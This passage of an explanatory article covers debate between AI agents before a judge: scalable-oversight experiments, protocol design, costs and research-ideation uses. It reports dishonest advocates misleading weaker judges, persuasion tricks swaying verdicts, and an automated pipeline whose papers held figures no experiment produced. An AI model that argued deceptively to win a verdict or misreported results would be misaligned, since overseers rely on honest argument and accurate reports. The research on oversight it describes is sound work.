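# Pro and con debate between AI agents with a separate judge

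## What a pro and con debate before a judge is

In a pro and con debate between AI agents, one agent argues for a claim, an answer or a plan, a second argues against it, and a judge that took no side reads the exchange and decides. The agents are nearly always large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The judge may be a person or another model. Developers use these debates to work on ideas, grade the output of other models and support decisions. Safety researchers study them because they might let people supervise AI systems that know more than the people do.

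Suppose a health service runs two clinics, and one patient in five misses an appointment. Staff propose an experiment in which they would send text reminders to every patient of the north clinic and to nobody at the south clinic for six weeks, then compare the missed appointments. Should the service run it?

The pro agent argues that missed appointments waste doctors' time, that text messages cost almost nothing, and that six weeks is long enough to see a change in a rate that high. The con agent objects that the comparison cannot show what caused a difference, because the south clinic's patients are older and may keep their appointments at a different rate with or without reminders. Each side then has one reply. The pro agent suggests comparing each clinic with its own record from last year, so that the age difference between the clinics no longer matters. The con agent answers that the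 south clinic added evening hours in March, which makes last year's record a poor baseline, and that staff could choose at random which patients in each clinic get reminders, at the same cost. The judge decides against the plan as written. The judge explains that using last year's record answers the objection about age, but the evening hours make that comparison unreliable too, and choosing patients at random would answer the same question while avoiding both problems.

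The judge might well have approved the plan if it had stopped reading after the pro agent's reply. The verdict also depends on the evening hours, which the judge learned about only from the con agent. If the con agent had made them up, the verdict would be wrong unless the pro agent or the judge noticed.

### The three roles

Two agents, called advocates or debaters, argue before a judge, which hears both and gives the verdict. Each advocate is usually assigned a side, which it must defend even if it would not have chosen it. In a looser form, a proposer gives and defends an answer while a critic examines it. In some versions, the critic may agree with the answer.

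Designers assign criticism to an agent other than the author because models often miss mistakes in their own work. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own half-written answer, with everything else unchanged. A model that corrected the error only in the user's message therefore had the knowledge to correct it in its own answer. Across 14 open-source models that do not reason at length before answering, models corrected the error on average 64.5% less often when it was in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of that gap. Presenting a mistake as someone else's helped much less when the models had made it unprompted, and they caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of such mistakes. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) draws on this work to argue for reviewing a text in a fresh session rather than the one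 that produced it.

Whether models also favour their own work is less clear. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, offered models from four families corrections that a checking program had confirmed as valid. The models rejected corrections to their own drafts no more often than fresh models did when judging the same drafts, although the sample was too small to rule out an effect of less than about 13 percentage points. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reran the experiments from four well-known papers and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to evaluators being unsure which answer was better. Overlooked errors are therefore a stronger reason than favouritism to use a separate critic.

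The judge is kept separate from the debaters because a judge who had argued would have a stake in the verdict. In the essay-grading system in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), one agent presents only an essay's strengths on a given criterion, another presents only its weaknesses, and both are instructed not to assign a score. A separate judge may still be biased if it is a copy of the same model as a debater. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) found that a model acting as judge tended to favour the advocate that ran on the same underlying model.

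### Round-table discussion

Much of the literature uses "multi-agent debate" for a different method, in which agents discuss a question as a group, exchanging answers and revising them until they agree or vote. The best-known version comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Several copies of a model answer a question independently. Each copy then reads the others' answers and writes a new one, and this step repeats for a set number of rounds. In one example, the copies must count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy first answered 225, and another gave the correct answer, 595. After reading the second copy's solution, the first changed its answer to 560 and then to 595.

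The agents in that exchange had no sides to defend, and no outside judge decided the outcome. Du and colleagues found the agents rather "agreeable" and noted that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer discussions and better answers.

Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate. Of the 151 designs in those studies, the group of agents decided the outcome in 52.3% and a judge decided it in 39.1%. Group discussion is meant to produce a better answer than one model gives alone, and the natural test is whether it beats a simple vote among the same models. A debate between two advocates before a judge is meant to help the judge choose well on a question the judge could not have settled unaided. Because the aims differ, a good result for one design is weak evidence about the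 other, and a reader told that "debate" works or fails needs to know which design the researchers tested.

### Origins

In common-law courts, opposing lawyers present evidence and arguments to a neutral judge or jury, and for centuries the Catholic Church appointed an official, the devil's advocate, to argue against declaring a candidate a saint. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a method for training AI. Two agents state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each agent for winning. The three researchers hoped, partly because of an analogy with complexity theory, that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Irving told Quanta Magazine, for *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, that the method grew out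 of Christiano's work on breaking hard questions into easier ones. Language models were then too weak to try it, so the researchers used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image-recognition program that saw only six pixels of each picture. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest agent took turns choosing them. OpenAI's announcement, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compared the agents to expert witnesses before a jury and conceded that people "might simply be poor judges".

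By 2023 language models could play both debaters and the judge from instructions alone, without being trained for debate. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking*, a paper from Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tencent, assigned one agent to the affirmative side, told a second to disagree as the negative side, and made a third the moderator. One test question asks how many times a circle turns while rolling once around another circle of three times its radius. The right answer is four, not the more obvious three, because going around the larger circle adds a turn. The negative side pointed this out, and the moderator accepted four. On 200 such trick questions, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% alone and 37.0% with debate, while the stronger GPT-4 scored 51.0% without debate. The verdict in a prompted debate is the end product, whereas the 2018 plan uses it as a reward to train the agents.

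### How researchers test a debate

Nobody can check the verdict on the two clinics, because that question has no known correct answer. Researchers therefore test debates on questions whose answers they already know. They usually take a question with one correct and one incorrect answer, assign an advocate to each answer, and record which one the judge picks. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct.

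*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. The advocates, many of them students from New York University's debate team, could read the whole story and show the judge short quotations from it. The judges answered 84% of the questions correctly.

Researchers interpret a figure like that by comparing it with two baselines. In the judge-alone baseline, the judge answers without hearing any argument. In consultancy, the judge questions a single advocate, who is equally likely to defend the right or the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its output. A rater who cannot check an answer is much like a judge with one possibly dishonest adviser.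 Their judges reached 74% accuracy in consultancy, ten percentage points lower than in debate. When GPT-4 replaced the advocates, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy.

Showing that debate beats consultancy does not show that it beats the judge alone, because consultancy can make a judge less accurate. Suppose a judge picks the right one of two answers 70% of the time unaided, 90% of the time with a consultant arguing for the right answer, and 40% of the time with a consultant arguing for the wrong one. If each kind of consultant appears half the time, the judge's accuracy in consultancy is (90 + 40) / 2 = 65%. If two opposing debaters cancel each other out, the judge stays at 70%, which is five points better than consultancy but no better than judging alone. A judge who believed every consultant would score 50%, regardless of how much the judge knew at the start.

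*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, with language models in every role. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine. Compared with the judge alone, debate helped when the advocates could read a text hidden from the judge (an information gap). When everyone saw the same material and the advocates were only more skilled (a capability gap), the results were mixed and any advantage was small. Kenton and colleagues called consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Quanta Magazine reported of the same experiments that "debate always led to more accuracy", but this is true only in comparison with consultancy.

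This objection does not undermine the 84% result in the experiment with the stories, because the judges would have been close to guessing without help. Before any argument, they gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance in nine debates out of ten.

Researchers can also measure how well judges do alone by asking each one for an answer both before and after the arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) did this in experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics. By design, about half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who dealt with a single consultant. The gain from debate is sizeable, but 57.6% is still a modest score on a choice between two answers.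 Results for AI judges were mixed.

Debate can also be compared with open consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for the answer it would have given anyway, so it never has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses open consultancy for this reason. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes double consultancy, in which the judge gets speeches for both answers but neither speaker sees what the other wrote. Because the judge gets both sides in either format, any advantage of debate over double consultancy must come from the advocates' replies to each other.

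Researchers hold three main views on how useful debate is. Irving and colleagues argue that opposing advocates help a weaker judge find the truth, because each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. A second view is that simpler methods, such as a single critique or a vote, work as well. Elasky and colleagues found that one independent critique brought most of the benefit of a full exchange with rebuttals. The third view is that judges reward persuasion whether or not it serves the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a study of 369 people, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that devices such as jargon and padding shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

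## How the advocates, the rounds and the judge are arranged

### Assigned and free sides

A builder first decides how each advocate gets its side. Most experiments assign both sides, so the judge always hears a case against the wrong answer, and researchers control how often each advocate argues for the right one. Language models do not always argue an assigned side well. Carro and colleagues worried that their debaters, which developers had trained to be truthful, would end up arguing the same position in different words, so they required each debater to keep to one general view of the topic throughout. Kenton and colleagues note that training for truthfulness may also handicap the debater assigned the wrong answer. If so, experiments with these models make debate look better than it would with models that argue either side equally well.

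An assigned opponent objects to right and wrong answers alike, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objects. A judge who thought an answer was 50% likely to be right should still think so after hearing that the opponent is against it. Only the content of the objection can change that estimate, such as a step the judge can recheck or a fact it can look up. In the debate about text reminders, the con agent would have opposed any plan, but the judge could weigh its point about the south clinic's evening hours.

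When a critic is free to agree with an answer, its objection is itself evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose the critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and half of all answers are wrong. An objection then raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 50% to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%, before the judge has read any of the critic's reasons. Elasky and colleagues use a critic of this kind. It reads the proposer's answer, records whether it agrees before the speeches begin, and cannot change its position afterwards. Both agents can win or both can lose. However, the critic may approve a wrong answer, and then nobody argues against it. Most of these critics' errors were of this kind, rather than invented faults in correct answers.

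Kenton and colleagues tested open debate, in which one advocate, the protagonist, defends the answer the model would have given anyway and the other opposes it. The protagonist was right on 88% of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of questions where everyone saw the same text, and 71% of questions with images. Compared with open consultancy, where a single advocate argues unopposed, judges in open debate did slightly worse when the model's answer was right and much better when it was wrong. Because the model's answer was usually right, open debate brought no clear overall gain, and on the hidden-text questions judges were more accurate overall with consultancy. A developer who uses verdicts as training rewards may still prefer open debate, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

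The builder also sets how strongly the advocates disagree. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* tested four instructions, ranging from demanding full consensus to forbidding any agreement. The debaters needed some disagreement to translate well, but forbidding all agreement did not produce the best translations. The paper suggests that constant opposition may have turned the debate into a contest to win.

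### Turns, speeches and sources

In a simultaneous round, each advocate writes its speech after reading only the earlier rounds. In a sequential round, the second advocate also reads the first advocate's speech from that round. *Debate with Judge*, Oracle's sample program for its agent toolkit, alternates pro and con for two rounds and then calls the judge, so con always speaks last. Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous rounds because earlier experiments had found that judges may lean towards the second speaker. However, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between simultaneous and sequential rounds.

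Simultaneous rounds treat the advocates equally, but the opening round contains no replies and neither side can answer the other's closing speech. Some designs mix simultaneous and sequential rounds. According to Motger and colleagues, parallel phases keep the agents' contributions diverse and sequential phases help them converge, but combining them makes the system more complicated. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) includes a format in which the judge's scores influence the speaking order and can silence an agent.

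Builders usually limit the length of speeches. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) held three rounds with at most 150 words per speech. Their consultants, who spoke alone, had 300 words per speech, so a judge read up to 900 words in either format. The limits also counter AI judges' tendency to prefer longer arguments. Carro and colleagues allowed only 100 words, to hold the attention of human readers, and Oracle's program allows three sentences.

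Extra rounds and advocates may not help. Kenton and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy when they cut the debate from three rounds to one. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking*, professional translators rated the output 3.69 out of 5 with two debaters, 3.58 with three and 3.49 with four. The researchers read a sample of the transcripts and found that debaters lost track of one another's views as the text grew longer. Newer models handle long texts better, so this result may no longer hold.

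Advocates often reason in private before they speak. Khan and colleagues gave each one a scratchpad that neither the opponent nor the judge could see. In their main experiments, each advocate also wrote 16 drafts of every speech, and a separate model picked the most persuasive. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, the judge chose between two drafts of each speech. This avoids the need for a separate model, but the judge then rules on speeches already selected to match its preferences.

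Advocates may also have sources that the judge lacks. Khan and colleagues hid science-fiction stories from the judge, as Michael and colleagues had done. The stories were about 7,000 tokens (words or word fragments) long. Hiding the text weakens the judge for the test, and a builder with a real document has little reason to do the same. On questions of this type, every judge Kenton and colleagues tested did best when it could read the article itself.

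### The judge and its verdict

Safety researchers usually choose a judge weaker than the advocates, to stand in for people supervising a stronger AI. Someone who only wants a good answer can use the best model available. The makers of Swarms, an open-source library for building groups of AI agents, suggest considering a more powerful model for the judge than for the advocates. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking*, however, translation quality depended more on the debaters' model than on the judge's. Translations scored 3.20 out of 5 with the small model Vicuna-13B in all three roles, 3.25 with GPT-3.5 only as the judge, 3.47 with GPT-3.5 only as the debaters, and 3.69 with GPT-3.5 in all three.

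The same researchers recommend that the judge run either on the same model as both debaters or on a model that neither debater uses. They base this on the finding that a judge favours its own model. With GPT-4 as judge, a GPT-4 debater beat GPT-3.5 by 136 verdicts to 52 on the negative side and by 120 to 77 on the affirmative side. This is limited evidence of favouritism, because GPT-4 was also the stronger model and may simply have given better answers.

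Setups also differ in how much of the exchange the judge reads. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which concerns training a model on another model's verdicts, compares three versions, in which the judge reads a solution alone, a solution with a critique, or a solution with a critique and a rebuttal. One model plays both debaters under different instructions.

Khan and colleagues also tried an interactive version in which the judge could comment or ask questions after each round, and both advocates saw what it wrote. Kenton and colleagues left this out of their experiments because it had brought no improvement, and Elasky and colleagues dropped it after preliminary runs showed no significant effect. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, telling the judge to reason step by step made no significant difference or lowered accuracy, perhaps because weaker judges then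 relied on their own reasoning and disregarded better reasoning from the advocates.

The simplest verdict only names a winner. Oracle's judge returns a record that gives the winner or a tie, a confidence between 0 and 1, the two to four strongest arguments, and a paragraph of reasons. If the model cannot produce the record in the required form, the program reports an error instead of inferring a verdict from free-form text. Carro and colleagues asked the judge for a choice and a confidence from 0 to 100, before and after the debate. They also tested panels of judges, though most systems use a single judge.

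The judge's confidence in an answer can directly set the debaters' rewards. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, if the judge is, for example, 75% confident that answer A is correct, the debater for A receives a small positive reward and the debater for B a small negative one. For work with no single right answer, such as an essay, the judge may instead score each criterion of a rubric.

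The judge's instructions also define what it means to win. Oracle's judge should pick a winner only if one side "clearly outargued the other", whereas the judge in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking* has to decide which answer is correct. A judge who followed Oracle's instruction literally would have to declare an advocate the winner for clearly arguing better, even if its answer was wrong.

Some judges merge the two advocates' answers instead of picking a winner. The merged answer is a new text that no opponent has criticized, unlike the two originals. In the clinic debate, a merging judge might propose sending reminders to randomly chosen patients at both clinics. That is probably better than the original plan, but no advocate has had the chance to point out that relatives may share a phone, so some patients in the group without reminders would see them anyway.

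Merging works best when each side has part of the truth. If one advocate says a rolling circle turns three times and the other says four, a compromise is useless. A merged answer is also hard to use in tests and training, because it may match neither original answer and does not show which advocate should receive the reward.

### Safeguards

A judge may favour an argument because of its place in the transcript. Khan and colleagues therefore had the judge read each debate twice, with the debaters in the opposite order the second time. Kenton and colleagues ran fresh debates with the answers reversed and found no significant change in average accuracy. Their judges often preferred one position, more so in debate than in other formats, but using both orders left the average preference unchanged. Kenton and colleagues concluded that randomising the order is enough. One reason for the different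 advice is that Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first when they used a single order, so a preference for either position would have distorted their accuracy figures.

Randomising the order cancels the bias across hundreds of test questions, but a single decision gets only one order. Having the judge read the debate again in the opposite order is more useful then, since a verdict that changes with the order is a sign that the arguments did not settle the question. In a sequential debate, swapping the printed order would put replies before the speeches they answer, so the builder has to rerun the debate with the other side opening.

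Khan and colleagues also used a program to check whether each advocate's quotations appeared word for word in the story. The program marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and they told the judge to trust only verified ones. This catches invented quotations but not genuine ones taken out of context, so the judge depends on the opponent to quote the surrounding lines. Other subjects need other checks, and FAR.AI's examples are links to scientific papers and code that the judge can run.

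Stopping early saves money, but the stopping rule has to suit the type of debate. A round-table discussion can stop when the agents agree. *HCP-MAD* (2026) describes a discussion between two different models that ends when they agree. If they keep swapping answers instead, the discussion also ends, and the question goes to a further stage. Advocates with assigned sides never agree, so the judge or a fixed limit has to end the debate.

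Elaborate stopping rules have a mixed record, at least in round-table discussion. The rule in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) adds up evidence after each round and stops when the odds reach about 19 to 1 either way. It cut model calls by a factor of 3.7 on grade-school maths problems, but raised costs by a factor of 2.1 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026), a short fixed limit balanced accuracy and cost better than rules based on the agents' answers.

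The following pseudocode describes a debate with assigned sides, simultaneous rounds and all three safeguards:

```
function debate(question, answer_A, answer_B, sources, max_rounds):
    transcript = empty list

    for round = 1 to max_rounds:
        # each advocate sees earlier rounds only
        speech_A = advocate_A(question, answer_A, sources, transcript)
        speech_B = advocate_B(question, answer_B, sources, transcript)

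        mark_quotations(speech_A, sources)
        mark_quotations(speech_B, sources)
        append speech_A and speech_B to transcript

        if judge_can_decide(question, transcript):
            stop the loop

    verdict_1 = judge(question, transcript with A first)
    verdict_2 = judge(question, transcript with B first)

    if verdict_1 = verdict_2:
        return verdict_1
    else:
        return "undecided"
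```

A sequential version would pass `speech_A` to `advocate_B`. A version with a free critic would replace `answer_B` with the critic's decision to agree or disagree.

### An early system: affirmative, negative and judge

The 2023 paper *Encouraging Divergent Thinking* introduced a system called MAD (multi-agent debate), whose pattern later builders copied. All three agents first receive the question and the rules. The affirmative debater gives an answer, then the negative debater objects and gives its own. The judge then decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution, and ends the debate if it has. Otherwise, the debaters speak again in the same order, for up to three rounds. If the judge is still undecided after the third round, it extracts the best answer it can from the whole transcript.

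In one debate, the two sides argued over how to translate a Chinese sentence that literally describes "eating up" an enemy division. The affirmative side translated it literally. The negative side proposed "eliminate an enemy division", because the Chinese verb can mean "annihilate" in a military context. The judge found both translations defensible and asked for another round. The affirmative side then argued that "eliminate" loses the sense of devouring, and the negative side replied that military writers often use the Chinese verb for complete destruction. The judge chose "eliminate", which is close to the reference translation, "destroy".

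Most debates needed only one round. When the researchers made every debate run for a set number of rounds, translation quality was highest after the first round, but even then it was lower than when the judge decided when to stop.

The judge also tended to side with the objector, who argued the negative side. In 200 debates with GPT-3.5 in every role, the negative side won 104 and the affirmative side 87, with nine ties. With GPT-4 in every role, the negative side won 124 to 67. The researchers believe this helped, because the first answer to a difficult question tends to be wrong. They had chosen questions whose obvious answer is wrong. On ordinary questions, where the first answer is usually right, the same tendency could do harm.

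### DebateWithJudge in the Swarms library

Swarms' *DebateWithJudge* is a ready-made component with a pro agent, a con agent and a judge that merges their arguments. A programmer can supply three agents or use the built-in ones, which run three rounds by default. The component first briefs each agent on its role, its opponents and the task. In each round, pro argues in favour, con answers pro's argument, and the judge evaluates both and writes a synthesis. That synthesis becomes the topic of the next round, where pro has to improve on the judge's evaluation. In the last round, the judge is told that its evaluation is final. A run takes three model calls for the briefings and three per round, or 12 with the default settings.

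In the example of the two clinics, the judge might end the first round by proposing to choose patients at random. In the second round, pro would defend that plan and con would look for its faults, such as relatives who share a phone. The loop fixes much of the weakness of a merging judge, because the advocates can examine each synthesis except the last. But the advocates no longer argue about the original question, and a mistake by the judge in the first round can affect everything after it. Con also speaks second in every round, so pro can answer con's objection only after the judge has ruled on it.

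The judge's instructions determine whether it can pick a winner. One sample prompt allows it to declare a winner or combine the best elements of both arguments. In a Swarms example about AI regulation, the judge's only instructions are to synthesise the strongest arguments from both sides and give balanced recommendations, so it has no way to report that one side was wrong.

Swarms recommends two or three rounds for most topics and four or five for complex ones. This practical advice does not come from a test, and the findings on extra rounds give it little support. The default output omits the first message of the conversation, which is pro's opening argument because the component does not record the task. Anyone checking the judge's work has to request the full transcript.

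### What a debate costs

A debate costs more than its speeches suggest, because each advocate has to re-read the exchange before it speaks. Over R simultaneous rounds, two advocates write 2R speeches. Before round r, each advocate reads the 2(r − 1) speeches made so far, so together they read 4(r − 1). Over all R rounds this adds up to 2R(R − 1). The judge then reads all 2R speeches, which brings the total reading to 2R². With speeches of 300 words, the figures are:

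| Rounds | Words written | Words advocates re-read | Words the judge reads | Total words read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 3 | 1,800 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 |

If the judge reads a three-round debate a second time in the opposite order, total reading rises from 5,400 to 7,200 words. Running a new debate in the opposite order instead doubles the original totals, to 3,600 words written and 10,800 read. Sequential turns add 900 words of reading to a three-round debate, because the second speaker also reads the first speaker's new speech in each round. A judge that checks after every round whether it can decide reads 12 speeches instead of six if the debate runs all three rounds, so early stopping saves money only if it happens often enough.

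Sources, drafts and private reasoning can use far more tokens than the speeches. If advocates read a 7,000-token story before each of six speeches, they read 42,000 tokens in total, not counting the debate itself. Writing 16 drafts of each speech in a three-round debate produces 96 drafts. Oracle's program allows 2,000 tokens for a three-sentence speech because models that reason at length use many tokens before they start the speech.

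Published comparisons of debate with a single model often don't count the tokens that the models read. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) gives a debate with six speeches and a verdict the same 960-token limit as a single long answer, but counts only the tokens the models write. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) criticises token-budgeting methods that ignore the text agents read from one another. The MAD system wrote 2.46 times as many tokens as a single model reasoning step by step. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) also counted the tokens read, and found that the same design used between 3.9 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. It tested a different model on different questions, so reading explains only part of the gap between the two results.

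### Deciding whether to hold a debate

Debate often brings no benefit, because many answers are right before it begins. Fan and colleagues ran the MAD design with the model Gemini 2.0 Flash on six sets of questions and compared the results with the answers the model gave on its own. On medical exam questions, debate corrected a wrong answer in 11.9% of cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 6.6%. On grade-school maths problems, the figures were 19.1% and 14.0%. In most of the remaining cases, the answer was right both before and after the debate.

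iMAD, short for "intelligent multi-agent debate", tries to predict which answers a debate would improve. The model first answers the question, argues for a plausible alternative, and makes a final choice with a confidence score for each view. All of this takes a single call. A program then measures 41 features of the question and the response, such as hedging words, words of contrast and ease of reading. A small neural network combines these with the confidence score into a number p between 0 and 1. A high p means that a debate is unlikely to help, either because the answer is right or because it is wrong in a way that debate would not fix. If p is below 0.7, the debate begins.

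iMAD does not use the confidence score alone because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong. DOWN, a simpler method that uses only confidence, reached 79.2% on the medical questions, compared with 82.0% for iMAD.

In training, the network learns from answers that researchers have marked right or wrong. The main part of its penalty is −(1 − p)² log p for a right answer and −2p² log(1 − p) for a wrong one. This is about 3.7 if the network gives a wrong answer a p of 0.9, but only about 1.9 if it gives a right answer a p of 0.1. Training therefore discourages skipping a needed debate more strongly than holding an unnecessary one. Two further terms penalise scores that conflict with signs of hesitation in the text, or that do not match how often answers are actually right.

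| Method | Medical questions: accuracy | Medical questions: tokens | Maths problems: accuracy | Maths problems: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.6% | 653 | 71.3% | 618 |
| Debate on every question | 81.9% | 4,034 | 76.4% | 3,446 |
| iMAD | 82.0% | 1,300 | 84.8% | 1,025 |

On the medical questions, iMAD held a debate in 13.5% of cases and used 68% fewer tokens than debating every question. The paper's headline token saving of up to 92% comes from a comparison with a larger discussion among five agents. On the maths problems, iMAD was also far more accurate than debating every problem, mainly because debate turned a right answer wrong in only 2.7% of cases instead of 14.0%. It still kept most of the corrections (16.2% of cases out of a possible 19.1%).

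The network is trained on whether each answer was right, not on whether a debate would have corrected it, so it has to infer from signs of hesitation which mistakes a debate would fix. This worked least well on MMLU, where many questions are short and factual and wrong answers often sound fluent and confident. On that benchmark, iMAD corrected 3.4% of answers through debate but skipped another 3.5% that a debate would have corrected. It used about 30% of the tokens needed to debate every question, and its accuracy was slightly lower, at 89.2% compared with 89.5%.

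## What the arrangement is used for

Developers use debate between agents to produce better ideas, such as a hypothesis worth testing, or to reach a verdict, such as which of two answers is better or whether to buy a share. These tasks rarely have a known correct answer, so developers usually measure success by having people or other models rate the result.

### What opposition is meant to add to an idea

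A good research idea has to be new, and also correct, feasible or useful. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, survey ways to get such ideas from language models. They expect debate and critique to encourage critical thinking and produce interdisciplinary ideas, but they present this as a tendency, not an established result.

The simpler of the two arguments for debate is that it encourages critical thinking. According to *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026), an agent working alone tends to confirm its own hypotheses because nothing in its task gives it a reason to disprove them. An agent that proposed text reminders for the two clinics would look for reasons that reminders work. A second agent, told to look for other explanations, is more likely to ask about the evening hours.

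An opponent of this kind removes or repairs weak ideas but does not have to supply new ones. To get new ideas, some developers instead arrange a discussion between different specialists. Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, trained an agent that can choose at each step to search the literature, challenge an assumption, write, or hold a simulated debate. The debate may be with a colleague from the same field or, at the most adventurous setting, with experts from distant disciplines. The trained agent's proposals covered 27.8% more research directions than the untrained model's. Training changed how the agent used all these actions, so the figure does not isolate the debates' contribution.

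### Panels with several roles

AutoResearchClaw turns a machine-learning topic into a finished paper in 23 stages, two of which include a debate. Before any experiment, an innovator proposes risky hypotheses, a pragmatist checks whether they fit the available hardware and time, and a contrarian looks for weaknesses. A synthesizer combines their contributions into two to four hypotheses that an experiment could refute. After the experiment, an optimist points out strong findings, a skeptic questions their statistical significance, and a methodologist checks whether other researchers could reproduce them. A synthesizer then separates supported claims from unsupported ones.

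The contrarian and the skeptic have assigned roles, as in a strict debate, but the synthesizer merges the contributions instead of picking a winner. Liu and colleagues also tried panels of two agents. These turned into a pro and con exchange, and their hypotheses were 23% less diverse than those from three agents. Five agents used 67% more tokens than three and increased diversity by only 8%. A strict pro and con debate may therefore be a poor way to generate a range of ideas, although less diverse hypotheses are not necessarily worse.

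To test the value of debate, the researchers removed both panels and ran the system on ten topics, keeping the best of three attempts at each. The average score of the finished papers fell from 5.62 to 4.25 out of 10, a larger drop than from removing any other single component. The number of papers that scored at least 5 fell from three to one. Because they removed both panels together, the test does not show whether criticising the hypotheses matters more than criticising the results.

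The scores are a weak measure. In the paper's most detailed example, they come from the system's own quality check, stage 20 of the pipeline. When Liu and colleagues removed the component that compares reported numbers with the experiment logs, the number of papers scoring at least 5 rose from three to five. A manual audit found that three of those five papers contained numbers that no experiment had produced.

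The same example shows that a contrarian can miss the key objection. The topic was cross-validation, a family of methods for estimating how well a model will do on new data. In the fully automatic run, all eight methods produced identical results, with an estimated bias of zero, so the results could not show which was best. The panel had approved the hypotheses without asking whether the methods would give different results. In another run, the researchers supplied scripted expert guidance that included an instruction to check for this. The contrarian then questioned whether the design could detect a difference, and the paper scored 8.0, compared with 4.0 for the automatic run. The guidance covered several stages, so the higher score can't be attributed to the contrarian alone.

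*Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes InsightAgents, a system that gives each agent different evidence instead of a different attitude. It collects papers on a topic, sorts them into three lines of research, and gives each of three expert agents a summary of a different line. Across 100 topics, 289 of the 300 pairs of experts shared no supporting papers.

Three experts each propose a research problem. They then rank the proposals without knowing who wrote them, and the one with the most points becomes the shared problem. Next, each expert suggests an approach, and a moderator combines the suggestions into a draft. A critic lists the draft's faults, the experts propose improvements, and the moderator revises the draft. The critic sees only the draft and a summary of the latest discussion, so the full history of the debate cannot influence it. After the last round,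 the moderator writes the final proposal and reports any unresolved objections as limitations.

In one debate about chatbots that remember their users, an expert proposed a limit on how strongly uncertain memories could influence a reply. Another expert objected that confidence alone was not enough, because a memory may be out of date or apply only in some contexts. The first draft included both points but left the limit vague. In the revision, the experts defined four levels of influence, which made the idea testable.

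InsightAgents is closer to a round-table discussion with an outside critic, because none of its agents has to defend or attack a fixed claim and nobody rules for one side. For the version without debate, the researchers gave all three summaries to a single agent. It chose a problem, drafted a proposal, reviewed the draft against the critic's criteria and revised it, all in one response. The model Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the two versions on 30 topics. A win rate of 50% would mean they were equally good.

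| Quality judged | Win rate of the version without debate |
|---|---|
| Novelty | 19.2% |
| Significance | 40.0% |
| Feasibility | 51.7% |
| Clarity | 42.5% |
| Expected effectiveness | 11.7% |
| Average | 33.0% |

The gap is large, but it may not be due to the debate alone, because the single agent also had no separate critic and no further rounds of revision. An agent that revised its draft as many times, or one that worked with only the critic, might have closed part of the gap. Feasibility hardly changed, even though the critic checks it.

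Two researchers ranked proposals on ten topics from the full system and three rival systems, but no person scored the version without debate. The models and the researchers preferred opposite proposals in only 7.3% to 10.0% of comparisons. The two researchers gave the same verdict only 44.0% of the time, mostly because one declared a tie where the other had a preference. Their rankings support the claim that InsightAgents beats its rivals, but they don't show that debate is the reason.

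### A maker and a critic

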